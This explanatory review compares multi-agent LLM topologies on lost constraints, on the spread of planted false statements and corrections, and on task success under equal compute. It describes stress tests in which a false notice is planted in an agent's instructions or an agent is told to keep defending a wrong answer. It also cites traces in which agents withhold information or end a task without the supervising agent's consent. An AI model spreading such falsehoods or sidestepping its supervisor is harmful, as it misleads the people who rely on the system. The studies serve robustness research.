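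Mazumder and colleagues explain such cases as a conflict between inputs, in which the merging agent discards a constraint that only a minority of branches carry. An agent combining several messages into one document has to choose what to keep, and it may treat a rule that appears only once as a detail. The researchers found almost no correlation between losses and the number of incoming messages, which suggests that being outnumbered isn't the main reason constraints are lost. However, the teams had only two to six agents, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The agents may also have dropped the rules because the rules didn't fit the kind of document they had to write.

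The score requires an exact match, so it counts a constraint as lost if an agent restates it in other words. In the 47 cases, the merging agent's output contained no whole word of the marked string, so the agent didn't copy part of the label, but it could still have stated the rule without it. The models are also small, and the most reliable of the four lost far fewer strings than the others, so a current frontier model may do much better.

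Another limitation is that the researchers wrote each task for one topology and never ran it in another. They balanced the tasks by field and complexity, but identifiers may be harder to preserve in tasks that call for a merge, whatever the topology. Running the same task once as a chain and once with merging branches would show whether the topology or the task makes the difference.

### Why votes and merges behave differently

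A vote combines several answers to one question, while a merge combines different content. In a vote, it makes sense to ignore something that only one agent reports. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and split four to one, the dissenter is right only 1.5% of the time. In a merge, a finding that only one agent reports may be the reason its branch exists. For example, if only the agent that studied the depot reports its charging limit, the limit is no less likely to be real because the agents that studied passengers and costs didn't mention it.

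Adding independent voters therefore makes a wrong majority less likely, but when each branch contributes an essential constraint, adding branches makes it more likely that the merge loses one. Suppose each constraint has a 67% chance of surviving the merge, the average per hop for GPT 4.1 mini in a merging graph. If the losses are independent, all the constraints survive 30% of the time with three branches and 14% with five.

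Agents that answer the same question can still be less accurate together than one agent alone if a model combines their answers instead of a program that counts them. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the star with a central agent did worse on average than a single agent, while a simple vote over the same kind of answers did best. On school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73% in the star after two rounds, 87% alone and 94% with a vote.

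A system can use both methods at different points. Five agents could read the depot's file and vote on the charging limit, which would protect against a random misreading. The editor would then receive the result along with the findings on costs and passengers, and could still leave it out.

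## In which topology does a false statement spread furthest?

A team of agents can spread a false finding as well as lose a true one. Suppose an outdated notice in the bus project gives the depot's charging limit as 20 buses instead of 12, and one of the six agents accepts it. In a one-way chain, the false limit can reach only the agents further down. In a star, it reaches the other agents only if the hub passes it on. In a fully connected group, all five other agents read it at once.

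Experiments with planted errors have produced conflicting rankings, even though the fully connected group looks like the most dangerous topology. Chains were the safest in one study and the most fragile in another. The results depend on where the error enters, how long the agents talk, what the researchers count as harm, and whether the other agents can check the statement.

### How an error moves from agent to agent

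Xie and colleagues tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains of four agents, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars of four, and AutoGen and CAMEL as fully connected groups of three. The researchers planted their outdated notice about a data source with the first agent and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

The false statement spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks, and to an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the error. The paper doesn't name the model the agents ran on, so it is hard to say whether a stronger one would do better.

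The error spread differently in each topology. In the chains, coverage rose in steps as one agent after another adopted the notice. In the stars, it jumped once the hub adopted the notice, because the hub then passed it to all the workers. LangGraph reached high coverage after two messages, and the fully connected groups were saturated within three.

Part of this difference in speed comes from team size. If one agent speaks at a time, a group of three needs three messages before everyone has spoken, and a chain of four needs four. In both, the error spread about as fast as the agents took their turns. Later agents in the chains could also read several earlier outputs, not just the one before, so the last agent may have read the notice more than once.

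To compare graphs without the frameworks' own prompts, Xie and colleagues gave five agents a random codeword and counted how many repeated it over five rounds. Over 20 trials of each graph, the average share of agents repeating it was 100% in a star, 98% in a fully connected group and 92% in a one-way chain. It was 82% in a chain with some reverse links added. Extra links can't reduce the spread in a simple contagion, so the 82% must be due to chance or a change in how the agents wrote their messages. The test also measures copying more than belief, because a codeword is neither true nor false and agents have no reason to reject it.

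Agents are also more likely to accept a claim that appears in their instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where it did so in 47% of runs. When they worded the message more credibly, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The full coverage in the first experiment therefore shows how far an error spreads once an agent has accepted it as an instruction, not how often agents accept a false message.

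### Does it matter whether the error starts at the hub?

In a star, how far a false statement spreads can depend mostly on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice at the hub, the infection rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they planted it at a worker. LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next and maintains the shared record, so a worker's error can reach the others only through the hub.

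The two low figures are hard to interpret because, in a team of four, the worker with the planted notice would account for 25% by itself. Either that worker often failed to repeat the notice, perhaps because the hub never called on it, or the figures exclude that worker.

An average can also hide two very different outcomes. Suppose a worker in the bus star reports the false limit, the hub believes it in one run out of ten, and everyone believes the hub. Coverage is one sixth in nine runs and complete in the tenth, so the average is 25%, even though no single run has 25% coverage.

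Other experiments found a much smaller contrast. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-4o-mini agents debate questions over ten turns, with each agent reading only its neighbours' messages. They told one agent to defend a wrong answer throughout. On common-sense questions, the other five ended at 53.5% accuracy when that agent was at the centre of a star and 55.5% when it was at the edge.

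One likely reason is that their star had extra links between its outer agents. The paper reports an efficiency score for each graph, which is the average of 1 divided by the distance between each pair of agents. A six-agent star without extra links would score 0.667, but the paper gives 0.833, the score for a star whose outer agents also form a ring. Each outer agent could therefore reach two neighbours without going through the hub. The false source also had ten turns to repeat itself.

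Huang and colleagues made a related comparison on programming problems, between faults in agents that assign work and faults in agents that do it. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Camel, in which one agent instructs another, scored 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the instructed agent was. Faults in the agent assigning the work did more harm in both systems, but only by four or five points. An engineer's bug can ruin a program without spreading to any other agent, so a measure based on the final program is less likely to set the hub apart from other agents.

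### Which topology loses the most accuracy?

Yu, Wang and colleagues ran the same test on five graphs and three kinds of question. The first figure in each table cell is the accuracy at the last turn in a team without a false source, and the second is the accuracy of the five honest agents in a team with one. All links run both ways, including those in the chain.

| Topology | Honest agents that read the false source directly | True-or-false facts | Common sense | School mathematics |
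|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, source at one end | 1 | 93.7% → 84.2% | 65.8% → 65.4% | 87.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 2 | 91.8% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 61.4% | 88.8% → 83.9% |
| Tree, source at the root | 2 | 92.6% → 75.0% | 62.9% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star with outer ring, source at the centre | 5 | 92.9% → 66.8% | 66.7% → 53.5% | 89.4% → 84.8% |
| Fully connected | 5 | 93.5% → 80.4% | 63.8% → 58.3% | 89.4% → 85.8% |

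The paper concludes that more connected teams are more vulnerable. The chain's good results on facts and common sense support this, but the fully connected group's results don't. That group has the most links, yet it did better than the star, the tree and the ring on facts, and it had the highest accuracy of the five graphs in mathematics. The differences in mathematics are small, though. The test had 113 questions, and the best and worst graphs were less than three points apart.

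Dilution may explain why the fully connected group did better than the star. In the fully connected group, each honest agent reads five colleagues, one of whom is wrong. In the star with its outer ring, an outer agent reads only the hub and two neighbours, so one of the three is wrong.

The eigenvector centrality of the false source fits the results on facts and common sense well. This measure gives an agent a high score if it is linked to other well-linked agents. The source's score was lowest in the chain, higher in the ring and the fully connected group, which tied, higher still in the tree, and highest in the star. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.9 on both facts and common sense. If a more central source does more harm, the correlation should be negative, though Yu, Wang and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that the measure fails. The measure had almost no relation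 to accuracy in mathematics, and five graphs are too few to establish a rule.

A second false source removed much of the fully connected group's protection, cutting its accuracy on facts from 80.4% to 58.5%. That was close to the star's 57.0%, while the chain still scored 81.4%. In mathematics, the fully connected group fell from first place to third. Each honest agent in the group now reads two wrong answers and three from honest colleagues, so the errors are no longer isolated.

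In a repeat of the test on facts, Claude 3 Haiku was much easier to mislead. By the last turn, accuracy had dropped from 78% to 29% in the chain, from 77% to 19% in the fully connected group and from 76% to 9% in the star. The chain again lost the least accuracy and the star the most, but even the chain lost 49 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues found almost the reverse. They put one faulty agent in each of six systems, ran them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and scored the final answers on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Scores fell by an average of 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in flat systems, where agents talk back and forth as equals, and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 9.2% and 12.1%, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

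Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge always has an answer from an agent that isn't faulty. Much of the protection may therefore come from having two agents do the same work.

### Why do the rankings conflict?

| Experiment | Agents and models | Where the error enters | What the researchers measured | Topologies, most affected first |
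|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, frameworks | 3 or 4, model not named | Instructions of the first agent | Share of agents that adopt the error | All at 100% except one chain at 89% |
| Xie and colleagues, codeword | 5, model not named | One agent, as a codeword | Share of agents that repeat it | Star, fully connected, chain, chain with reverse links |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues, facts | 6, GPT-4o-mini | An agent that defends it at every turn | Accuracy of the other agents | Star, tree, ring, fully connected, chain |
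| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Usually the agent that does the main work | Quality of the final answer | Chain, flat, hierarchical |

Chains have few routes between agents, which can explain why they did so well in one experiment and so badly in another. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' chain, the false source had a single neighbour, and all the other agents had the question and could answer it themselves. In Huang and colleagues' chains, the faulty agent wrote the code that later agents worked on. Having only one route limits an error's spread when agents can work without the message, but leaves them no alternative source when they need it.

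Lower coverage also doesn't guarantee a more accurate final answer. Suppose the false charging limit enters the one-way bus chain at the checker, the fifth of the six agents. It can reach only the checker and the editor, so coverage never exceeds a third. But the editor writes the report, so the report is wrong. If five agents vote on the limit instead and two of them believe the false one, coverage is higher, at two fifths, but the answer is right.

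The gap between topologies also depends on the number of turns. With GPT-4o-mini, the chain was 2.5 points ahead of the star on facts at the second turn and 17 points ahead at the tenth. With Claude 3 Haiku, the gap between the chain and the fully connected group shrank from 37 points at the third turn to 10 at the tenth. An experiment that stopped after three turns would suggest that a chain gives Claude strong protection, when it mostly delays the damage. Long discussions also look more harmful when the source repeats its claim at every turn than they would after a single mistake.

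Comparisons between frameworks are also hard to interpret because frameworks differ in much more than topology. LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars with four agents, but across all runs with credibly worded messages, the false claim reached the final output in 99.7% of LangGraph runs and 42.2% of CrewAI runs. The figures for the chains and fully connected groups all lay between 94% and 99.7%, so the two stars differed from each other far more than the chains differed from the fully connected groups. Xie and colleagues suggest that the gap between the stars comes from how each framework routes and coordinates messages.

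Agents' instructions can matter just as much as topology. Self-collaboration, one of the chains Huang and colleagues tested, scored 76.2 on programming without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one. When the researchers added an instruction that let agents challenge what they received, the score with the faulty agent rose to 70.7. This 27-point gain, with the same topology, is larger than the 18-point difference between chains and hierarchical systems in the same study.

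The mix of tasks may also have affected the ranking. A faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6 points in programming but 4.7 in translation. One of the two chains and one of the two flat systems ran only the programming task, while both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks. Depending on how the average weights the tasks, this could make the hierarchical systems look more resilient than they are.

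Finally, agents resist some false statements better than others. One false source lowered the scores of Yu, Wang and colleagues' teams by an average of 16 points on facts but only 4 in mathematics, where an agent can redo the calculation. Nothing the agents already knew could contradict the notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which was about the project itself, or the invented owner's name that Zeng's relays passed on faithfully. The depot's charging limit is the same kind of fact, unless an agent can reread the source file.

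### Can corrections spread in the same way?

If agents recognize an error, more links can help them correct it. Yu, Wang and colleagues also had one agent defend stereotypes while the others judged whether they were true. The honest GPT-4o-mini agents stayed at or near 100% accuracy in every topology, and the agent told to defend the wrong answer was partly corrected too. Its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the fully connected group, where it read five objections every turn, but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

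This resistance depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the honest agents' accuracy on stereotypes fell from about 96% to about 70%, with little difference between a chain, a tree and a fully connected group. Dense exchange spread corrections only when agents initially held on to the right answer.

More links also seem to help when nobody plants an error. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed in early 2025. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a formula combined these with its neighbours' verdicts for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4o and a high weight on each agent's own verdict, accuracy was 79% when agents had two neighbours and 85% when they had six. Agents with six neighbours also reached a unanimous verdict sooner, in 3.4 rounds rather than 5.1.

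GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B gained three and five points from the extra neighbours. Chance could account for gains of this size, since the paper reports only that standard errors were below 0.09, or nine points. The faster agreement is a more consistent finding, but Han and colleagues warn that denser groups run a greater risk of becoming confidently wrong. Dense links expose the minority to the majority's verdict, which helps if five of seven agents start out right but works against the other two if five start out wrong.

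Corrections can also travel down a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked unsupported claims that models produced spontaneously in chains of two or three agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers.

When one agent passed unsupported claims to another, the second agent corrected 35% of them and weakened another 19%. It left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse, and most of the rest disappeared. Over three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, as the agents deleted or spoiled some true claims.

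The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains and Llama always came third, so the score may have fallen partly because the model changed. A separate test with all six orders helps distinguish this from the effect of revising earlier answers. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last, which suggests that it benefited from the earlier answers. Chains that ended with Llama scored about 0.27. By this rough comparison, a little over half of the improvement came from revising earlier answers and the rest from ending with a different model.

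These agents had an advantage over those in Xie and colleagues' chains because they could see the question again and already had some knowledge of photosynthesis. A chain can evidently reduce errors when its later agents have a basis for judging what they receive.

How noticeable an error is also affects how far it spreads. In Huang and colleagues' programming tests with GPT-3.5, most systems handled broken syntax better than code that ran but did the wrong thing. Raising the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the performance of three of the six systems, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for a correction. In one Camel conversation, an agent asked another to fix a planted bug, and the second agent also fixed an older bug that neither had mentioned. Side effects like this help explain why planted errors sometimes improved a result.

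The later an error is corrected, the more work has to be undone. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a software project, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively. These numbers grow almost automatically with later intervention because they count the work done before it. They measure how much a developer would have to redo, but not whether a late correction is less likely to succeed.

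Links carry both errors and corrections, so an intermediate number of links may work best. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, traced how right and wrong outputs spread through graphs of different densities. Moderately sparse graphs typically performed best because they held back errors but still let useful information through. This agrees with the earlier debate experiments in which agents that read only two neighbours did about as well as agents that read everyone.

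Shen and colleagues then built EIB-Learner, a method that designs a topology by combining link patterns from a dense graph and a sparse one. Fitting the topology to the task makes sense given the *NetSafe* results, where the same six GPT-4o-mini agents did best on facts when linked in a chain and best on mathematics when fully connected.

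## Which topologies do better on real tasks?

Quiz questions and planted errors make experiments easy to control, but developers mostly want agents for longer jobs, such as analysing a company's accounts or repairing a program. These jobs require an agent to use tools and react to what they return. Kim and colleagues published a large comparison of topologies on such work in December 2025 and extended it in April 2026. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a team design and one of six benchmarks.

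They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The independent team had three agents that never communicated, the star had three workers and a hub, and the fully connected team had three agents that debated for three rounds. The hybrid team was a star with some direct links between its workers. Every design had the same tools and task prompts. The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

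### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Star | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |
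| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

The last three columns give each team's change relative to the single agent, so the star's +81% in finance means it succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with the single agent's 34.9%. In planning, every team did worse than the single agent, which succeeded on 56.8% of tasks. The hybrid team's rate was 39% lower, the smallest drop, and the independent team's was 70% lower, the largest, at 17.0%. The figures for software repair and command-line tasks are averages over nine models, each of which attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark.

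Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily agents can divide the work. In a financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. PlanCraft's tasks come from the game Minecraft, where the player combines items to make new ones. Each action changes the stock of items, so an agent can't plan the next action without knowing the last. In the bus project, agents could study costs and passengers separately. The schedule for installing chargers would be harder to divide, because each installation changes how much power is left for the next.

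This explanation is plausible, but it relies mainly on one benchmark at each extreme. The paper also gives each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and reports that teams start to lose at about 0.40. Finance and planning scored almost the same, 0.407 and 0.419, and finance is above the threshold even though teams won on it. The researchers also considered teams' losses when assigning the scores, so the scores can't independently predict those losses.

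### Do teams stop paying off above 45%?

Kim and colleagues propose that using a team stops improving results once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, and the team can still introduce new ones.

The 45% threshold comes from a 19-term equation fitted to the first four benchmarks, in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.063 − 0.408*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit falls to zero at *P* = 0.154, slightly above average. The paper converts this to about 45%, which is below the average of 46.6%, so the threshold is approximate at best.

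With all six benchmarks included, the term that makes the benefit shrink had a *p*-value of 0.004, which is the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if none existed. But runs on the same benchmark resemble each other, and a property that differs only between benchmarks has just six values in the data. Allowing for this raised the *p*-value to 0.105. Separately, correcting the original *p*-value for the number of terms tested raised it to 0.084.

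Three of the 19 terms stayed significant after the correction for multiple tests, and only one also stayed significant after the check for similar runs. That term was the single agent's success rate on its own. It mainly shows that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well, though Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation of the threshold.

The two newer benchmarks provide better evidence. In 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether any team would beat the single agent. In the nine cases where the single agent scored at least 45%, the best of the four teams beat it only once, even though picking the best of four results favours the teams.

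Below 45%, the rule is less useful to a developer choosing a design in advance. In the nine cases in that range, the star, the fully connected team and the hybrid each beat the single agent five times, while the independent team did so eight times. With 20 tasks per case, many of these differences could be due to chance. Chance also makes the rule look better than it is, because a lucky single agent is more likely to score above 45% and an unlucky one below it.

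### How large should a team be?

Most of the teams had three workers. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Flash, performance improved up to seven agents and then declined. With Pro, the fully connected team peaked at a smaller size, and the star gained little beyond five agents.

These results don't fit the paper's claim of a hard ceiling at three or four agents. That claim relies on a formula for the number of turns a team of *n* agents needs, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. The researchers fitted it to the average turn counts of designs with one to four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of topology. With three agents each, the independent team took 11 turns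 and the fully connected team took 26.

The model each agent runs on may matter more than the topology. On web research, stars that combined different models scored 12.6 points lower on average than stars in which every agent used the stronger model. Stars that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company did better with the strong model as the workers (42% for Claude) than as the hub (37%). The gap was in the same direction for the OpenAI and Google models, but it was only two to five points for each company, which is too small to rule out chance.

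### What does an error amplification of 17.2 mean?

The paper's summary also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a star limits the amplification to 4.4 times. According to the revised version of the paper, these figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces, which are the records of what agents wrote and did during a run. They are not ratios of failure rates, although an earlier version defined them that way.

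In the same table, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average, so it failed 53.4% of the time. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or about 1.18 times as often.

| Design | Published amplification factor | Average success rate | Failure rate divided by the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
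| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Star | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or about 1.9. A ratio of 17.2 is possible only if a single agent fails less than 6% of the time. The fully connected team has a published factor of 7.8, even though it failed slightly less often than the single agent.

These success rates appear to cover only the first four benchmarks, but the two newer ones don't support the large factors either. On software repair, the ratio was 1.16 for the independent team and 1.03 for the star. On command-line tasks, it was 0.99 for the independent team and 1.10 for the star.

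Checking by a hub or by other agents may well reduce errors, but other figures in the paper also suggest that the effect is much smaller than a factor of four. Teams whose agents could check each other's work had factual error rates 22.7% lower on average than a single agent's, while the independent team's rate was 4.6% higher. The share of runs with a logical contradiction was 12% to 19% for single agents, 17% for the independent team and 9% for the star.

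The amplification factor also did little to predict success. Its own term was not significant in the equation for all six benchmarks (*p* = 0.658). In the earlier version, the factor seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools (*p* = 0.007), but with six benchmarks this effect changed sign and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.332). Only the factor's combination with the single agent's success rate remained significant when the researchers allowed for similar runs, and it was no longer significant after the correction for multiple tests. Each design has a single factor for all models and benchmarks, so the equation can't separate the factor's effect from other differences between the designs.

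Later theoretical work still uses the two numbers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), for example, derives a theorem about error amplification and compares its predictions with the published results for each architecture. Failure rates that differ by less than a fifth give little support to a theory that predicts a large difference between independent and centralized agents.

### Did the teams simply use more computation?

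Kim and colleagues write that they gave all designs the same number of reasoning tokens, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a fully connected team could take up to 27 and a star up to 45 (three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds). The single agent also had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the star, and their success rates were almost equal, so the star must have used about three times as many tokens.

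Extra computation could therefore account for part of the gain in finance, but not for the losses in planning, where the teams did worse despite their higher limits. The paper attributes those losses partly to agents having to share a fixed budget, which is hard to reconcile with the limits it lists.

Comparing a team with one run of a single agent has a similar problem. *PACE* (2026) explains that this comparison mixes the effect of coordination with the benefit of extra answers.

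Tran and Kiela avoid this problem by using a fixed budget of thinking tokens. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions that require several facts, their results depend on the size of the budget.

| Total thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
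| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent outscored every team. At 10,000, the debate and independent-answer teams caught up, probably because each agent had enough tokens to reason properly. The chain remained four points behind, so a small budget can't be the only reason it does worse.

In the runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the chain also seems to have failed by losing correct answers and drifting away from the question. On the harder set of questions, only the single agent was right in 124 cases and only the chain in 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The chain also considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities in these cases, and often strayed off topic. The wider search helped in the 72 cases that only the chain got right, because the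 single agent had often never considered the correct answer.

The chain also did better when the input was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of Qwen3-30B's input text with random words, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead no matter how many they added. A long or cluttered source file is therefore not enough reason to expect a chain to do better.

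Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, counted model calls instead of tokens. They used an automatic process to improve the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, with the same number of calls for each. All agents ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team used 32 calls per task and the single agent used 18.

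The process had left the planner and the critic with empty prompts, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. In effect, the executor worked alone, and the other two roles only added expense. The team scored 0.185 on an online shopping benchmark and the single agent scored 0.245, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger model might make better use of the two extra roles, but the experiment didn't test one.

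### Do the results hold for newer models?

Kim and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 that they had not used to fit their equation, but only on web research.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Star | Fully connected | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

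The star and the fully connected team again did best, and the team's advantage was smallest for GPT-5.2, which had the strongest single agent. However, the independent team now beat the single agent with both Gemini models. The equation had predicted that the hybrid would do best with all three models, scoring 56%, but the hybrid scored 39% to 44% and never came first. In tests within the original benchmarks, the same approach had picked the best design 87% of the time. A developer with a new model would do better to run a small test than to rely on the equation.

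A small study outside these benchmarks found little benefit from extra agents. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) compared one, two and three agents on 15 tests of controlling a microscope, using five models. Pass rates covered a similar range with one agent and with two, but a single agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. Adding a third agent did not consistently improve results.

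The strongest evidence for teams comes from long tasks where a program can score each attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran agents on Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours each on 12 tasks. It compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone, so having more agents could not explain a team's advantage.

Results varied greatly by task. When 100 agents classified points in a graph, twenty teams of five scored 77.6, no better than independent agents, but two teams of 50 both scored 100. When the task was to infer structure from gravity measurements, one team of 100 scored only 27.5, far below the smaller groups. Where the best team size changed as the number of agents grew, it increased. The paper still warns that a single team isn't a safe choice for every task, and running several separate teams keeps one bad approach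 from affecting all the agents.

Web research also seems to suit teams that share what they find. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B through a shared hub and gave them 100 difficult search questions. The agents' average individual accuracy rose quickly as the team grew and levelled off at about five agents. This is better evidence that sharing helps than a higher team score alone, which could come from having more answers to choose from. Each agent also made fewer searches, because it could use what the others had found. But the total work still grew with the team, and *AgentFugue* did not compare the teams with a single agent given the same total.

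Frontier labs have run much larger teams, but their results provide little evidence about topology without a comparison. In one such run, described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the researchers moved agents between problems and passed on insights themselves, and nobody tried the task with a single agent. The paper also concludes that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger, which fits the general idea behind the 45% rule, if not its exact threshold.

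### What failed runs reveal

Success rates don't show why a team of agents failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both imitate a software company. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and listed 14 ways teams fail. Three experts then refined the definitions until they largely agreed on how to apply them. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. On a test set, it found 77% of the failures that experts had marked.

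The 14 failure modes fall into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | repeating steps, not recognizing that the task is finished, disobeying the task's requirements | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent | 32% |
| Verification | stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 24% |

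In one trace, an agent responsible for a phone app knew what format the username had to have but did not tell the supervising agent, which did not ask. The supervisor repeatedly tried to log in with the wrong username, and the task failed. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures, compared with 16% for repeated steps and 12% for not recognizing that a task was finished. A single agent can make both of those more common mistakes, so they are not evidence that communication was the problem. However, experts may have missed some cases of withheld information, since an omission is harder to see in a trace than a repeated step.

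Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking topologies. In the initial set of traces, MetaGPT and ChatDev wrote programs with GPT-4o, HyperAgent repaired software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and AG2 solved school mathematics problems with GPT-4. A higher failure rate could reflect a harder benchmark, a weaker model or different prompts. Cemri and colleagues also had no single-agent runs for comparison, so the rates don't show whether using multiple agents made failure more or less likely.

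A change within one system is more informative. In ChatDev, one agent sometimes ended a conversation without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%. The agents and the model stayed the same, so the workflow probably caused some of the failures.

Little comparable data exists on newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same failure classes to runs with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash, and finds fewer failures of most kinds with Gemini. But its overall shares for disobeying the task, disobeying a role and losing the conversation history match Cemri and colleagues' figures to the first decimal place, so they are probably the original numbers rather than an independent measurement.

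Other studies suggest that topology affects the kind of failure even when success rates are similar. In the microscopy tests, teams of two more often exceeded their time or call limits, while single agents more often finished the task without using the required tool. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, in 1.8% of the star's runs, 3.2% of the fully connected team's and 12.4% of the hybrid's. The hybrid had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom, which gave its agents more chances to misunderstand each other.

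*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated the probability of future events. When agents criticized each other's forecasts, a correct minority view disappeared. In a sequential pipeline, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The paper suggests that developers could predict such failures from a system's design, but one question for each pattern is too few to test that.

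## When does theory predict that an error will take over?

The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment reached every agent in five of six frameworks, while in other experiments a false statement stayed with one or two agents. To predict which will happen, several research groups have borrowed a method from epidemiology. They compare how fast agents pick up an error with how fast agents drop it.

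### How the model works

Xie and colleagues give each agent *i* a probability *s*ᵢ(*t*) of holding the false statement in round *t*. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the statement from one neighbour in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it.

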